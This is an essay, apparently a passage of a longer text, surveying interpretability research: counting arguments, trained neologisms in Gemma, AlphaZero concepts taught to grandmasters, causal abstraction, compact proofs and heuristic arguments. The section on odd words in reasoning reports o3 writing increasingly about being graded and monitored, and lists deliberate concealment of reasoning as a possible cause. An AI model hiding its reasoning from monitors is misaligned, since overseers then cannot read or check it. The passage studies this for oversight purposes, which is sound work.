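$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^n = 2^{n+1} - 1.$$

A million words is a generous limit on what somebody could read about one network. That is longer than *War and Peace* and would take 70 hours to read at 238 words a minute. If a word carries about 10 bits, a million words carry $10^7$ bits. A network with 32 billion 16-bit weights has about $5 \times 10^{11}$ bits, roughly 50,000 times as many. There are $2^{5 \times 10^{11}}$ ways to set those weights but only about $2^{10^7}$ descriptions of a million words, so almost none of the settings can have a complete description of that length.

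Some different settings of the weights make a network behave identically. For example, if two neurons in a layer swap places and keep their connections, the network's behavior doesn't change. But in a network with 64 layers of 25,000 neurons, all such swaps account for only about 20 million of the 500 billion bits. Reading the weights themselves is impractical. Suzuki and Wang estimate that a person reading without stopping would get through about 4 billion bits a year. At that rate, reading these weights would take more than 120 years.

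The counting argument applies to networks whose weights could be anything. Trained networks are a tiny and unusual selection of these, and some have very short descriptions. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Its training program and the random numbers the program used determine all its weights, provided the computers do their arithmetic the same way each time. This description is complete and much shorter than the list of weights, but it is useless as an explanation because the only way to learn anything about the network from it is to repeat the training.

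For a language model, the same kind of recipe has to include the training text, which can run to trillions of words and take up more space than the weights. There may be a shorter description that nobody has found. Engineers can often round weights from 16 bits to 4 without much loss of performance, so at least some of the detail doesn't matter. But rounding makes the description only four times shorter, and it would need to be 50,000 times shorter to fit into a million words. Researchers have to study trained networks to find out whether they are simple enough for that.

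Neither argument applies to partial explanations, because they don't have to distinguish one network from every other. Identifying 50 neurons among the 286,000 that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for one token takes only about 700 bits. Giving a 16-bit strength for the connection between each pair, in both directions, takes about 40,000 more. That is equivalent to about 4,000 words, which a person can read in twenty minutes. If those 50 neurons really do carry out the step that matters, the reader doesn't need a description of the rest of the network, which would fill a library.

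Suzuki and Wang draw this conclusion themselves. They recommend that researchers explain only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for a given use, and that regulators assume every explanation will be incomplete. Where worse performance is tolerable, people could instead use a simpler system that can be completely explained.

It is difficult to know what a partial explanation leaves out. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a car's differential, the set of gears that lets the wheels on either side turn at different speeds. A description of the gears predicts very precisely how they will turn, and it will obviously stop working when the teeth wear down and slip. Explanations of circuits in language models seldom have such clear limits. An overseer worried about deception needs to know that nothing outside the 50 neurons can change the result, and showing this could take much more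 work than describing the neurons.

### What a new theory can save

A new theory gives people a new language for writing explanations. At first sight, the mathematics suggests that this hardly matters. If $U$ and $V$ are any two universal programming languages, then

$$C_U(y \mid x) \le C_V(y \mid x) + c_{U,V},$$

where the constant $c_{U,V}$ is the same for every $x$ and $y$. To describe something in $U$, one can always write a program that translates $V$ into $U$ and then add the description in $V$. The constant is the length of the translator. Changing the language can therefore never shorten the best description of anything by more than a fixed amount.

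A fixed amount soon stops mattering to a mathematician who studies longer and longer strings, but it can matter a great deal to a person. If $U$ is ordinary language and $V$ is the language of a new theory, the translator is a textbook, which each person has to read only once.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that teaching a theory of neural networks takes a million words, or $10^7$ bits. Explaining one behaviour takes 12,000 words without the theory and 2,000 with it, so the theory saves 10,000 words, or $10^5$ bits, per explanation. After $10^7 / 10^5 = 100$ explanations, the total saving equals the number of bits needed to teach the theory.

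| Behaviours explained | Words to read without the theory | Words to read with the theory, including the textbook |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 1,002,000 |
| 100 | 1,200,000 | 1,200,000 |
| 1,000 | 12,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 120,000,000 | 21,000,000 |

Learning the theory makes sense for a researcher who expects to study thousands of behaviours, but not for somebody who wants to understand only one. It may also have a benefit that the table doesn't show, because people can keep the main points of a 2,000-word explanation in mind while they think about what follows from it, which is much harder with 12,000 words.

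Word counts probably understate the effort of learning. Wolfram, who has developed the programming language Wolfram Language for about forty years, has watched people learn its more abstract parts. They usually spend months or years getting used to particular cases before they suddenly grasp the general idea, and they can move up only one level of abstraction at a time. But Wolfram adds that people can now learn ideas that once seemed impossibly strange through education, without needing bigger brains. Wolfram also notes that specialised vocabulary has a drawback even for those who have learned it, because it makes some things quick to say but anything slightly different awkward.

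A theory can shorten each of a thousand explanations by $10^5$ bits only if the explanations have that much in common. If each network does each task through its own set of accidental mechanisms, no theory will shorten the explanations. For instance, the trigonometry behind the small adding network was much less help in explaining language models.

A theory that would save a great deal of work is no use to people who never learn it. In the interview with Patel, Deutsch mentions Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin. Nothing about Hall's brain prevents this, but Deutsch expects that he will never want it enough to go through the process of learning.

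## New words and concepts for what machines represent

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people will need many new words for AI. These neologisms can name machine concepts that people don't have, or give machines human concepts they lack. Learning a new word takes much less effort than learning a language or a theory of neural networks, but it can still change what people are able to discuss.

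Their argument starts from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. In 2016, for example, the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with the 37th move of a game against the champion Lee Sedol, which it won. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the move followed a general pattern that people still haven't worked out. They expect that even concepts people and machines seem to share, such as positive sentiment or good code, will turn out to differ.

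They then treat understanding a model as a problem of communication, in which people have to refer to the machine's concepts and convey their own. Communication needs a suitable level of detail. A record of every multiplication in a network has too much, and a test score has too little. Words that stay in use usually fall in between, and a word for one exact arrangement of the chairs around a table would be too detailed. People can also combine words, so someone who knows "house" and "boat" can make sense of "houseboat". The three researchers conclude that the field should try to coin words for the concepts that people and machines don't share.

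The "can't" in their title is too strong, because they concede that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept if people accept a "long and cumbersome" description. The case for new words is then that people can't easily think or talk in long definitions.

Hewitt and colleagues also consider the reply that larger models will come to share human concepts anyway. They answer that machines that surpass people will widen the gap, because they will do things that people by definition don't yet know how to do. But superhuman results alone don't show that a machine has a concept people lack. A chess program can beat everyone by looking further ahead with concepts that any club player has.

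### Adding a word to a model

A language model has a table that holds a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary. It looks up these numbers first and does all its later arithmetic on them. Hewitt and colleagues add one new word $w$ with its own embedding $E_w$, and freeze everything else. They then collect examples. Each has a request $x$ that contains the new word, an answer $y_c$ that fits the intended meaning, and an answer $y_r$ that doesn't. Training changes only $E_w$, to achieve

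$$\min_{E_w}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r)\big],$$

where the loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls as the model comes to favour $y_c$ over $y_r$. Nobody writes a definition, so the word means whatever makes the preferred answers more likely. If a request doesn't contain the word, the model behaves exactly as it did before.

In the first experiment, the researchers asked Gemma, an open model from Google, to "ensure" that its answers had between 400 and 600 words, or between 600 and 1,000. None of its answers to the requests kept for testing had the right length. When the researchers replaced "ensure" with the new word, many more did.

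For the second experiment, they trained a word to mean something like "different from your previous answers". They used a stronger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to write several answers to each request, each one after seeing the ones before. They then had Gemma guess a secret whole number from 1 to 9. Someone who guesses at random finds it within $n$ guesses with probability

$$1-\left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^n,$$

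which is 69 per cent for 10 guesses and over 99 per cent for 40. Gemma usually says 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20 per cent chance of success. With the new word its guesses varied much more, and it needed far fewer of them.

Both experiments carry a human concept into a machine. Understanding AI requires carrying concepts from the machine to people, which the researchers tried once. They had Gemma score its own answers and trained a word to mean "good" by Gemma's standards. Gemma gave its answers an average score of 3.8 out of 5 when asked for "extremely good" ones in this sense, and 3.2 when asked for "extremely not good" ones. Asked for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma wrote an effusive one in the "good" case and refused to give one in the "bad" case. The experiment revealed something about Gemma's preferences, but people can already express it in English.

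### Asking the model for a definition

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple concepts in a 4-billion-weight version of Gemma, using 2,100 examples for each, and then asked the model what the words meant. Gemma could often give a definition, although the training contained none. It described the word for deliberately wrong answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers" and compared such answers to "a digital shrug".

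A model can make up a definition as easily as a fact. To check the definitions, the researchers replaced the new word in the request with each definition and measured how the answers changed. In the table, 0 per cent is Gemma's ordinary behaviour and 100 per cent is the behaviour in the training examples.

| Concept | New word | Gemma's description of it | Gemma's best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
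| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions usually worked nearly as well as the words. The clearest failure was the description of the word that made Gemma say "like" all the time, which produced only a third of the word's effect. A good score doesn't prove that a description is right, because "answer briefly" and "answer as if you were in a hurry" could shorten answers equally well. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, the test can show that a description is behaviourally faithful, but not that it matches what happens inside the network.

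Gemma offered a surprising synonym, "lack", for the word that produced single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym because two models respond to it as if it meant "brief", though people don't use it that way. But people can understand the new meaning as soon as they are told it, because the models attached an unexpected word to a familiar concept.

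The most complex word in the study is harder to explain. It stands for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability. Someone could put this word into every request and get such answers without knowing what they have in common, so having a word for a concept is not enough to understand it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede this, and say that a successful neologism has to refer to something just beyond what people already understand, that they can grasp with help.

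A label can be useful before that happens. Astronomers infer dark matter from its gravitational effects and still don't know what it consists of, but having a name for it has helped them measure and argue about it for decades. An invented name can also stop people from assuming too much. When researchers at OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, they called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would prefer an invented name, as a reminder that whatever the neuron tracks probably isn't quite what people mean by sentiment.

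### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

In chess, researchers have tested whether people can learn a machine's concept without a label for it. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess entirely by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for concepts that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

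AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that follows the suggestions many moves ahead. From any position, the search produces a preferred line of play and several worse ones. Schut and colleagues assumed that AlphaZero prefers a line because some concept is more present in it than in the others, such as active pieces, or less present, such as the loss of a piece. They also assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction $v$ in the network's activations. Let $z_t^+$ be the activations $t$ moves into the preferred line, and $z_t^-$ those at the same point in a worse line. The researchers looked for a $v$ with as few non-zero entries as possible (strictly, the smallest sum of absolute values) such that

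$$v \cdot z_t^+ \;\ge\; v \cdot z_t^- \quad \text{for every } t \le T,$$

or the reverse for a concept that the line avoids. The condition also needs some margin, since a $v$ made up entirely of zeros would satisfy it as written. To concentrate on difficult ideas, they used positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

This gave them many directions, most of which were useless or already familiar. They first checked which ones they could teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept being taught. They trained this student on some of these positions and tested it on others. Training it instead on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped it much less. This test of teachability removed 97.6 per cent of the directions.

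They then checked for novelty. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through the network, and as many from human games. In one late layer, the activations for AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, against 7,857 for the human games. For each concept they asked whether it was easier to build out of the main directions in AlphaZero's games, $u_i^{a}$, than out of those in human games, $u_i^{h}$. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors:

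$$\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{h}\Big\rVert^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{a}\Big\rVert^2.$$

They kept a concept only if its score was positive for every number of directions $k$ they tried. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2 in 100 candidates passed both filters. The score measures novelty only indirectly, because an idea that players know can still be rare in human games if they seldom get a chance to use it.

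All four grandmasters had won a world championship title of some kind. Each first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's own lines for these puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
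|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(The published table gives the fourth player +6, which would be right for 7 out of 16.)

Every player improved, but the numbers are small. Of the 13 concepts, players did better on 8, the same on 3 and worse on 2. If gains and losses were equally likely, at least 8 of the 10 changes would be gains about 5 per cent of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. This error looks too small, because whole-number changes in that pattern would give a standard error of at least about 0.3. The gain is probably still more than luck, but that is less certain than the published figure suggests.

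The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. The players may have learned the particular concepts, or just that the natural move is usually wrong in this experiment. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but reply that top players look for surprising moves anyway. A second group of grandmasters could have settled the question by studying AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions before taking the final test. The researchers ran this comparison on the computer student, but they had only four grandmasters.

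### What the players could say

The grandmasters could explain individual moves very well. In one position, a grandmaster chose White's natural move, developing a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, where Black can chase it away with a pawn, and then retreats it to e3. The black pawn now stands on h6, which weakens the protection of Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better game. Without the pawn on h6, the sacrifice would lose. After seeing the line, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's move clever and gave two good reasons for it.

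In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn push in front of White's king. The grandmaster explained what the queen move was for and called the pawn push "not natural". The same grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before studying AlphaZero's lines and two of the four new ones afterwards.

In their published comments, none of the players names the concept that links the two positions, and the researchers couldn't name it either. They describe it roughly as using the opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own pieces and restrict the opponent's, but warn that this may miss much of it and that it may not be clear what the examples have in common. When they compared the concept's direction with those for known chess concepts, they found links to controlling space and recapturing pieces, which help describe the concept but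 don't define it.

If the players did learn the concept, they learned to use it without being able to define it. This is common in chess, where students learn from puzzles. By de Regt's criterion, the players would have some understanding, since they found good moves without doing AlphaZero's calculations. Such understanding would be less useful to people who oversee an AI system, because they have to explain what they find to each other, which is hard if each of them has only a feeling for it.

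Training didn't always work. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes a concept that involves gaining space while a pawn behind. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle on this concept before the training. In a later puzzle on it, the same player rejected the right move because Black could try to hold on to the extra pawn. Players also sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a more familiar one.

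### New combinations of old ideas

Chess players already knew all the elements of AlphaZero's plans. Grandmasters have long provoked pawn weaknesses and sacrificed queens, but the combination surprised them. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) had already found that many human chess concepts can be decoded from the network's activations, although AlphaZero was not trained on human games. Perhaps, then, machine concepts are only combinations of human ones, and people need no new concepts to understand them.

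A combination of familiar concepts can still be a new concept. Momentum is mass multiplied by velocity, and physicists would find it much harder to think about collisions if they had to track mass and velocity separately. The length of the combination also matters. Any English description combines familiar words, so almost everything people can describe is in some sense a combination of human concepts. People can quickly learn a machine's concept if it joins three familiar ideas, but one that takes ten thousand familiar ideas and their exceptions is practically as foreign to them as a concept with no familiar parts.

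AlphaZero's concepts seem closer to the first case, since some players apparently learned them from four examples each. But the researchers had discarded every concept they couldn't teach to another program, so we can't tell from the study how many of AlphaZero's concepts are too hard for people.

### Concepts without a human counterpart

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an alien concept as one that a machine uses and that nobody can effectively translate into human terms. They think interpretability depends on the conjecture that networks have few or no alien concepts that are vital to their behaviour. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, want researchers to go looking for them. If $M$ is the set of distinctions that a model represents and uses, and $H$ is the part of it that people can adequately express, their subject is the remainder,

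$$X = M \setminus H.$$

They argue that present methods would seldom find anything in $X$. A probe needs labelled examples, and even when researchers search without labels, they tend to judge what they find by whether they can label it. That researchers keep finding familiar concepts is therefore only weak evidence that $X$ is empty. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers have seen no sign of other civilisations in such a large universe.

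Pierucci and colleagues also offer a counting argument. If a network has $N$ possible states, there are $2^N$ ways to divide them into two groups, far more than people could ever describe. But nearly all of these divisions are arbitrary and no network uses them, as they accept, so counting them can't show that a trained model has any alien concepts.

Evidence would have to come from experiments. Under their proposal, researchers should be able to find the same internal structure repeatedly in different contexts. Changing it should affect the model's behaviour in specific ways that changing a random direction by the same amount does not. Attempts to say what the structure represents should also keep failing or contradicting one another while the structure stays the same. A new combination such as a mermaid wouldn't qualify, because people who know about women and fish understand it immediately.

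Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature that is active for a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. The phrase "a disappointed expectation" roughly describes all four. But if the feature were inactive for many other disappointed expectations, and its effects were regular enough to predict, the model would be representing something more specific than the phrase describes.

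The hardest condition to establish is that human descriptions fail. The neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to make no sense until somebody looked at the words it was predicting, and a better idea might also explain any other structure that people have failed to describe. Researchers could give several teams the same structure and test every description on new inputs, as Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues did with Gemma's descriptions. They could also teach people from examples alone, as Schut and colleagues did. If people learned to predict the structure's activity but no description worked, the concept would be new to them but learnable. It would be a serious candidate for an alien concept only if good teaching also failed, for many learners over a long time.

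### Odd words in models' reasoning

Some models already write words in their chain of thought that their developers struggle to interpret. In March 2026, OpenAI published a study of how the reasoning of its model o3 changed as the company trained it, partly by rewarding correct final answers. The model wrote more and more about how somebody might grade or monitor it, using unexpected terms such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". These terms were rare at first. As training continued, they became more common and referred more often to some form of oversight outside the model's assigned task.

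These words look ordinary, so the researchers noticed them only after extensive manual review. They could then work out roughly what the words meant by checking how often the words referred to something outside the task at each stage of training. "Watchers" is therefore rather like "lack", in that the usage is odd but the idea is familiar. But the same word changed meaning during a single training run, so a glossary made early in training would have misled anyone who used it later.

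Other passages are much stranger. In one, o3 wrote "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". OpenAI classifies "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows" as words that sometimes appear in degenerate reasoning, which doesn't explain what they do there.

*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) lists six possible causes of the strange words in models' chains of thought, several of which could operate at once. The words may belong to a new language in which the model thinks more efficiently. They may be accidental habits. If the model happened to repeat a word just before a correct answer, training would have reinforced the repetition along with the good reasoning. Or they may be filler that helps the model leave an unproductive line of thought. The other possible causes are deliberate concealment, aimless drift, and conflict between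 different tendencies in the model.

Removing the words should hurt a model's performance a lot if they are a language, and little or not at all if they are an accidental habit. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reports that a 2025 study by Jose found that models performed considerably worse when illegible passages were removed. This counts against a purely accidental habit, but it doesn't show that the words mean anything, because removing useful filler would have the same effect. A commenter on 1a3orn's post adds that a model may do worse because it isn't used to text without them. Replacing "illusions" with some other word each time would be more informative. If the model then did just as well, "illusions" would have no particular meaning there, and if it did worse, researchers would have a reason to look for one.

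Sullivan and Koller explain why training allows such language. Let $x$ be the question, $z$ the written reasoning and $y$ the correct answer. The model's expected reward is its probability of reaching the answer by any route,

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z).$$

The reward is the same whether or not a person could read $z$. Sullivan and Koller prove that training of this kind puts no limit on how far the reasoning can drift from human language, whereas training a model to imitate written solutions does. The proof does not show that this drift will happen.

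They looked for it in three small models, which they trained on school maths problems by both methods. To measure legibility, they gave other models the first part of each piece of reasoning, without the question, and had them guess the answer it was leading to. Llama's and Gemma's reasoning was harder to follow after reward training than after imitation, but Qwen's showed almost no difference. Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after answering, which fits Sullivan and Koller's view that drift arises when a model has to discover new ways of reasoning. None of the three models wrote anything as strange as o3's worst passages.

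Sullivan and Koller also ran the reward training five times for each model, on the same problems. Copies of Llama and Gemma from different runs were worse at following each other's reasoning than copies trained by imitation, which suggests that the reasoning drifted differently in each run. If the same happens in large models, people who want to read their reasoning will have to work out the vocabulary again after every training run.

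## Mathematics for explaining networks

Mathematics has sometimes made a whole class of systems understandable at once, whereas new words name concepts one at a time. An encouraging precedent is statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that explains how matter behaves in bulk from the motion of its molecules.

### What made gases simple

Four litres of air contain about $10^{23}$ molecules. Nobody could list their positions and speeds, let alone understand the list. But a few quantities are enough to describe the air for most purposes, and the ideal gas law relates them:

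$$PV = nRT.$$

Here $P$ is the pressure, $V$ the volume, $n$ the amount of gas, $T$ the temperature and $R$ a constant. Nineteenth-century physicists explained this law by treating pressure as the combined effect of countless small impacts on the walls of the container. For $N$ molecules of mass $m$, they obtained

$$PV = \tfrac{1}{3}Nm\langle v^2\rangle,$$

where $\langle v^2\rangle$ is the average of the squared speeds. Putting the two equations together shows that temperature measures the molecules' average energy of motion. People had been using thermometers for about two centuries without knowing this.

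The method works because the molecules of a gas are interchangeable and nearly independent, so the random differences between them cancel out. An average over $N$ independent molecules typically differs from its expected value by a fraction of about $1/\sqrt{N}$, which for $10^{23}$ molecules is three parts in a trillion. It also helped that physicists were asking about totals, not which molecule would hit a particular spot on the wall.

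Networks are in some ways easier to study than gases because researchers can observe the whole learning process, as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out. Before training, when the weights are random, the neurons in a layer are also interchangeable, and theorists can describe a very wide layer as a population without following individual neurons.

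Training then gives the neurons different jobs, so they aren't interchangeable the way nitrogen molecules are. A neuron for Colorado can't replace one for the *Titanic*. Some of the questions are different too. A model's average error is an aggregate, like pressure, but whether the model will deceive its overseers on one input in a million is more like a question about a handful of molecules. Mathematics for explaining networks therefore has to handle dissimilar parts and rare events.

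### When an algorithm describes a network

Causal abstraction defines mathematically when a simple algorithm counts as a description of a complicated system. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses it to answer the old philosophical question of what it takes for a physical system to carry out a particular computation.

In an example adapted from theirs, there are four inputs, each 0 or 1. The algorithm checks whether the first two are equal and whether the last two are equal, and answers "yes" if the two checks agree. The first layer of the network computes

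$$h_1=\max(0,x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\max(0,x_2-x_1),\quad h_3=\max(0,x_3-x_4),\quad h_4=\max(0,x_4-x_3).$$

If $u = h_1+h_2$ and $v = h_3+h_4$, the later layers amount to

$$y=\max\big(0,\;|u-v|-0.99\,(u+v)\big),$$

where $y = 0$ means "yes" and anything higher means "no".

$h_1$ and $h_2$ are both 0 if the first two inputs are equal, and one of them is 1 otherwise, so this pair of neurons seems to correspond to the algorithm's first check. We can test this by running the network on 0, 0, 0, 1. Only the first pair of inputs is equal, and $y$ is 0.01, which means "no". We then run the network on 1, 0, 0, 0, record $h_1$ and $h_2$, and put these values into the first run. In the algorithm, the same swap changes the first check from "equal" to "unequal". The two checks now give the same result, so the algorithm's answer becomes "yes". In the network, $u$ and $v$ are now both 1, which makes $y$ equal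 to 0, so its answer also becomes "yes".

The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if every such swap has matching effects. More generally, let $\tau$ translate states of the network into states of the algorithm, and let $\omega$ translate each intervention $i$ on the network into one on the algorithm. The definition requires that

$$\tau\big(\text{result of the network under } i\big)=\text{result of the algorithm under } \omega(i).$$

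This can distinguish between algorithms that always give the same outputs. For example, another algorithm compares the first input with the third and the second with the fourth, then checks whether these comparisons agree. It gives the same answer as the original for all 16 combinations of inputs, because both output "yes" exactly when the number of 1s is even. But it isn't an abstraction of this network, because 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 1 both make all four $h$'s zero, so nothing after the input records whether the first and third inputs are equal.

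A larger network may spread a variable over many neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into the same number of new variables. They swap the value of one new variable between two runs and convert the result back into activations. They train the map until the swaps have the effects that the algorithm predicts.

### Maps that fit anything

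The definition rules out almost nothing if the alignment map can be any reversible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under such maps, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that the inputs can be put in a (perhaps endless) list, as texts can, and that different inputs produce different activations in every layer. It also assumes that every output can be reached from every layer and that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the layers.

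Roughly, if the activations always identify the input, a complicated enough map can contain the whole algorithm. It can decode the input, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and supply activations that produce that answer. This doesn't work for the four-input network, because the inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 1 give the same activations after its first layer. Language models seem to lose much less information about their inputs, so such a map is harder to rule out for them.

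Sutter and Minder's group tested this on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". Only the larger models learned to do this. But with flexible maps, the researchers could perfectly match a sensible algorithm for the task to models of every size even before training. The weights were still random at that point, so networks that had learned nothing appeared to implement the algorithm.

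Philosophers had already met this problem. An early proposal was that a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping links the states of the two, but critics showed that this definition was far too permissive. The usual remedy in interpretability is to allow only linear maps, which amount to rotating or stretching the axes used to measure the activations. This assumes that networks store information along straight directions. Another remedy is to test the map on unfamiliar cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed.

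A year later, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can mislead too. Suppose one direction in a model's activations records whether the subject of a sentence is a man (−1) or a woman (+1), and a perpendicular direction controls whether the verb is singular (negative) or plural (positive). The model never connects the two. For both "the man" and "the woman", the value along the second direction is −0.5, so the verb is singular. A new variable defined along the diagonal between the two directions is $\sqrt2$ higher for the woman than for the man. Swapping the woman's value into the sentence about the man therefore adds 1 along each of the original directions. The value along the second direction rises to +0.5, and the model writes "the man are". The swap makes it look as if the model has a rule that women take plural verbs.

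The researchers found such a false rule in a Pythia model with a billion weights. Nobody would believe that rule, but they also found a more plausible one in Llama 3.1, which has 8 billion weights. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a 1. Using a linear map, the researchers found a variable in Llama that seemed to represent this carry, because replacing its value with the one from a sum without a carry tended to change the answer from 91 to 81. But when they deleted the two dimensions that the map used, Llama's accuracy at addition only fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Models sometimes compensate for deleted parts, so this isn't conclusive, but the variable could probably control the answer without being part of how Llama adds.

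Llama 3.1 is the largest system in these studies, and even there the researchers examined only one variable in two-digit addition. More fundamentally, nobody has a principled way to decide which maps to allow. More experiments with the same definition wouldn't settle this, because the right choice depends on how networks store information. This gap is better evidence for the second premise, that we lack concepts, than the fact that many neurons have no labels.

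### Proofs that get shorter

A correct explanation should also save work. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) made this measurable in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer had one layer, one attention head and 8,320 weights. On average, the transformers were right for 99.92 per cent of possible lists.

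The attention head gives larger numbers more attention and copies whatever it attends to into the output. Each increase of 1, such as from 30 to 31, multiplies the attention by about 3.4.

Running a transformer on all 16.8 million lists proves how accurate it is, and requires no knowledge of its mechanism. Knowing how the transformer is put together allows a much shorter proof. Its output is the sum of contributions from a few paths. Gross and colleagues showed that if it handles certain simple lists correctly, with at most three different numbers in each, it must also handle the more varied lists built from them. Still shorter proofs use details of the mechanism, such as how attention depends almost entirely on a number's size and not on its position.

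| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | $2^{47}$, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simple lists | $2^{25}$, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the details of the mechanism | $2^{21}$, about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but without tracking what some terms have in common | $2^{21}$, about 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first and loses less than five percentage points. Its advantage grows with the length of the lists. With five numbers instead of four, running every list would take about 80 times as many operations, while the second proof would take only about 1.6 times as many by the researchers' formula.

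Shorter proofs guarantee less because a proof has to cover the worst case for whatever it doesn't track. If two errors always cancel but the proof treats them separately, it must allow for both pushing the transformer towards the wrong answer. The 70.2 per cent is the accuracy that can be guaranteed from a particular account of the mechanism, not an estimate of accuracy, and its distance from 99.92 per cent roughly measures what that account leaves out. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantees tended to be better for transformers that fitted the account more closely.

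Ayonrinde and Jaburi value the method because it rewards explanations that are both accurate and simple, which their other criteria leave to judgement. The method is also hard to cheat, because a plausible explanation of a network gets no credit unless it makes the proof shorter or the guarantee stronger.

The worst-case assumption becomes a serious problem in larger networks. Even in these small transformers, Gross and colleagues found that replacing several grids of weights with simple approximations caused only a small error in practice. But a proof had to allow for an error orders of magnitude larger, which made the guarantee worthless. The errors mostly cancelled, but the researchers could not briefly explain why. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why errors don't build up from layer to layer. Yip and colleagues, who held the account of modular addition to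 the same standard, also worked with small networks trained for one task. The method has not yet been applied to anything close to a language model.

### Estimates that assume independence

People often reason successfully without proof. The digits of π look random, so most mathematicians expect 7 to make up a tenth of them in the long run, although nobody has proved it. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed turning such reasoning into mathematics. One makes an estimate by assuming that two quantities are unrelated, then corrects it on finding a connection. They call this kind of reasoning a heuristic argument.

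Suppose a network does something disastrous only when three of its neurons fire together, and each fires on one input in a thousand. If we assume the neurons are independent, we estimate that this happens on one input in a billion. Someone then examines the weights and finds that the first two neurons respond to the same feature and always fire together, so the estimate rises to one in a million. If they later find that the third neuron fires only when the first does not, the estimate falls to zero.

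For two quantities $X$ and $Y$, the correction is the second term in

$$\mathbb{E}[XY]=\mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]+\kappa[X,Y],$$

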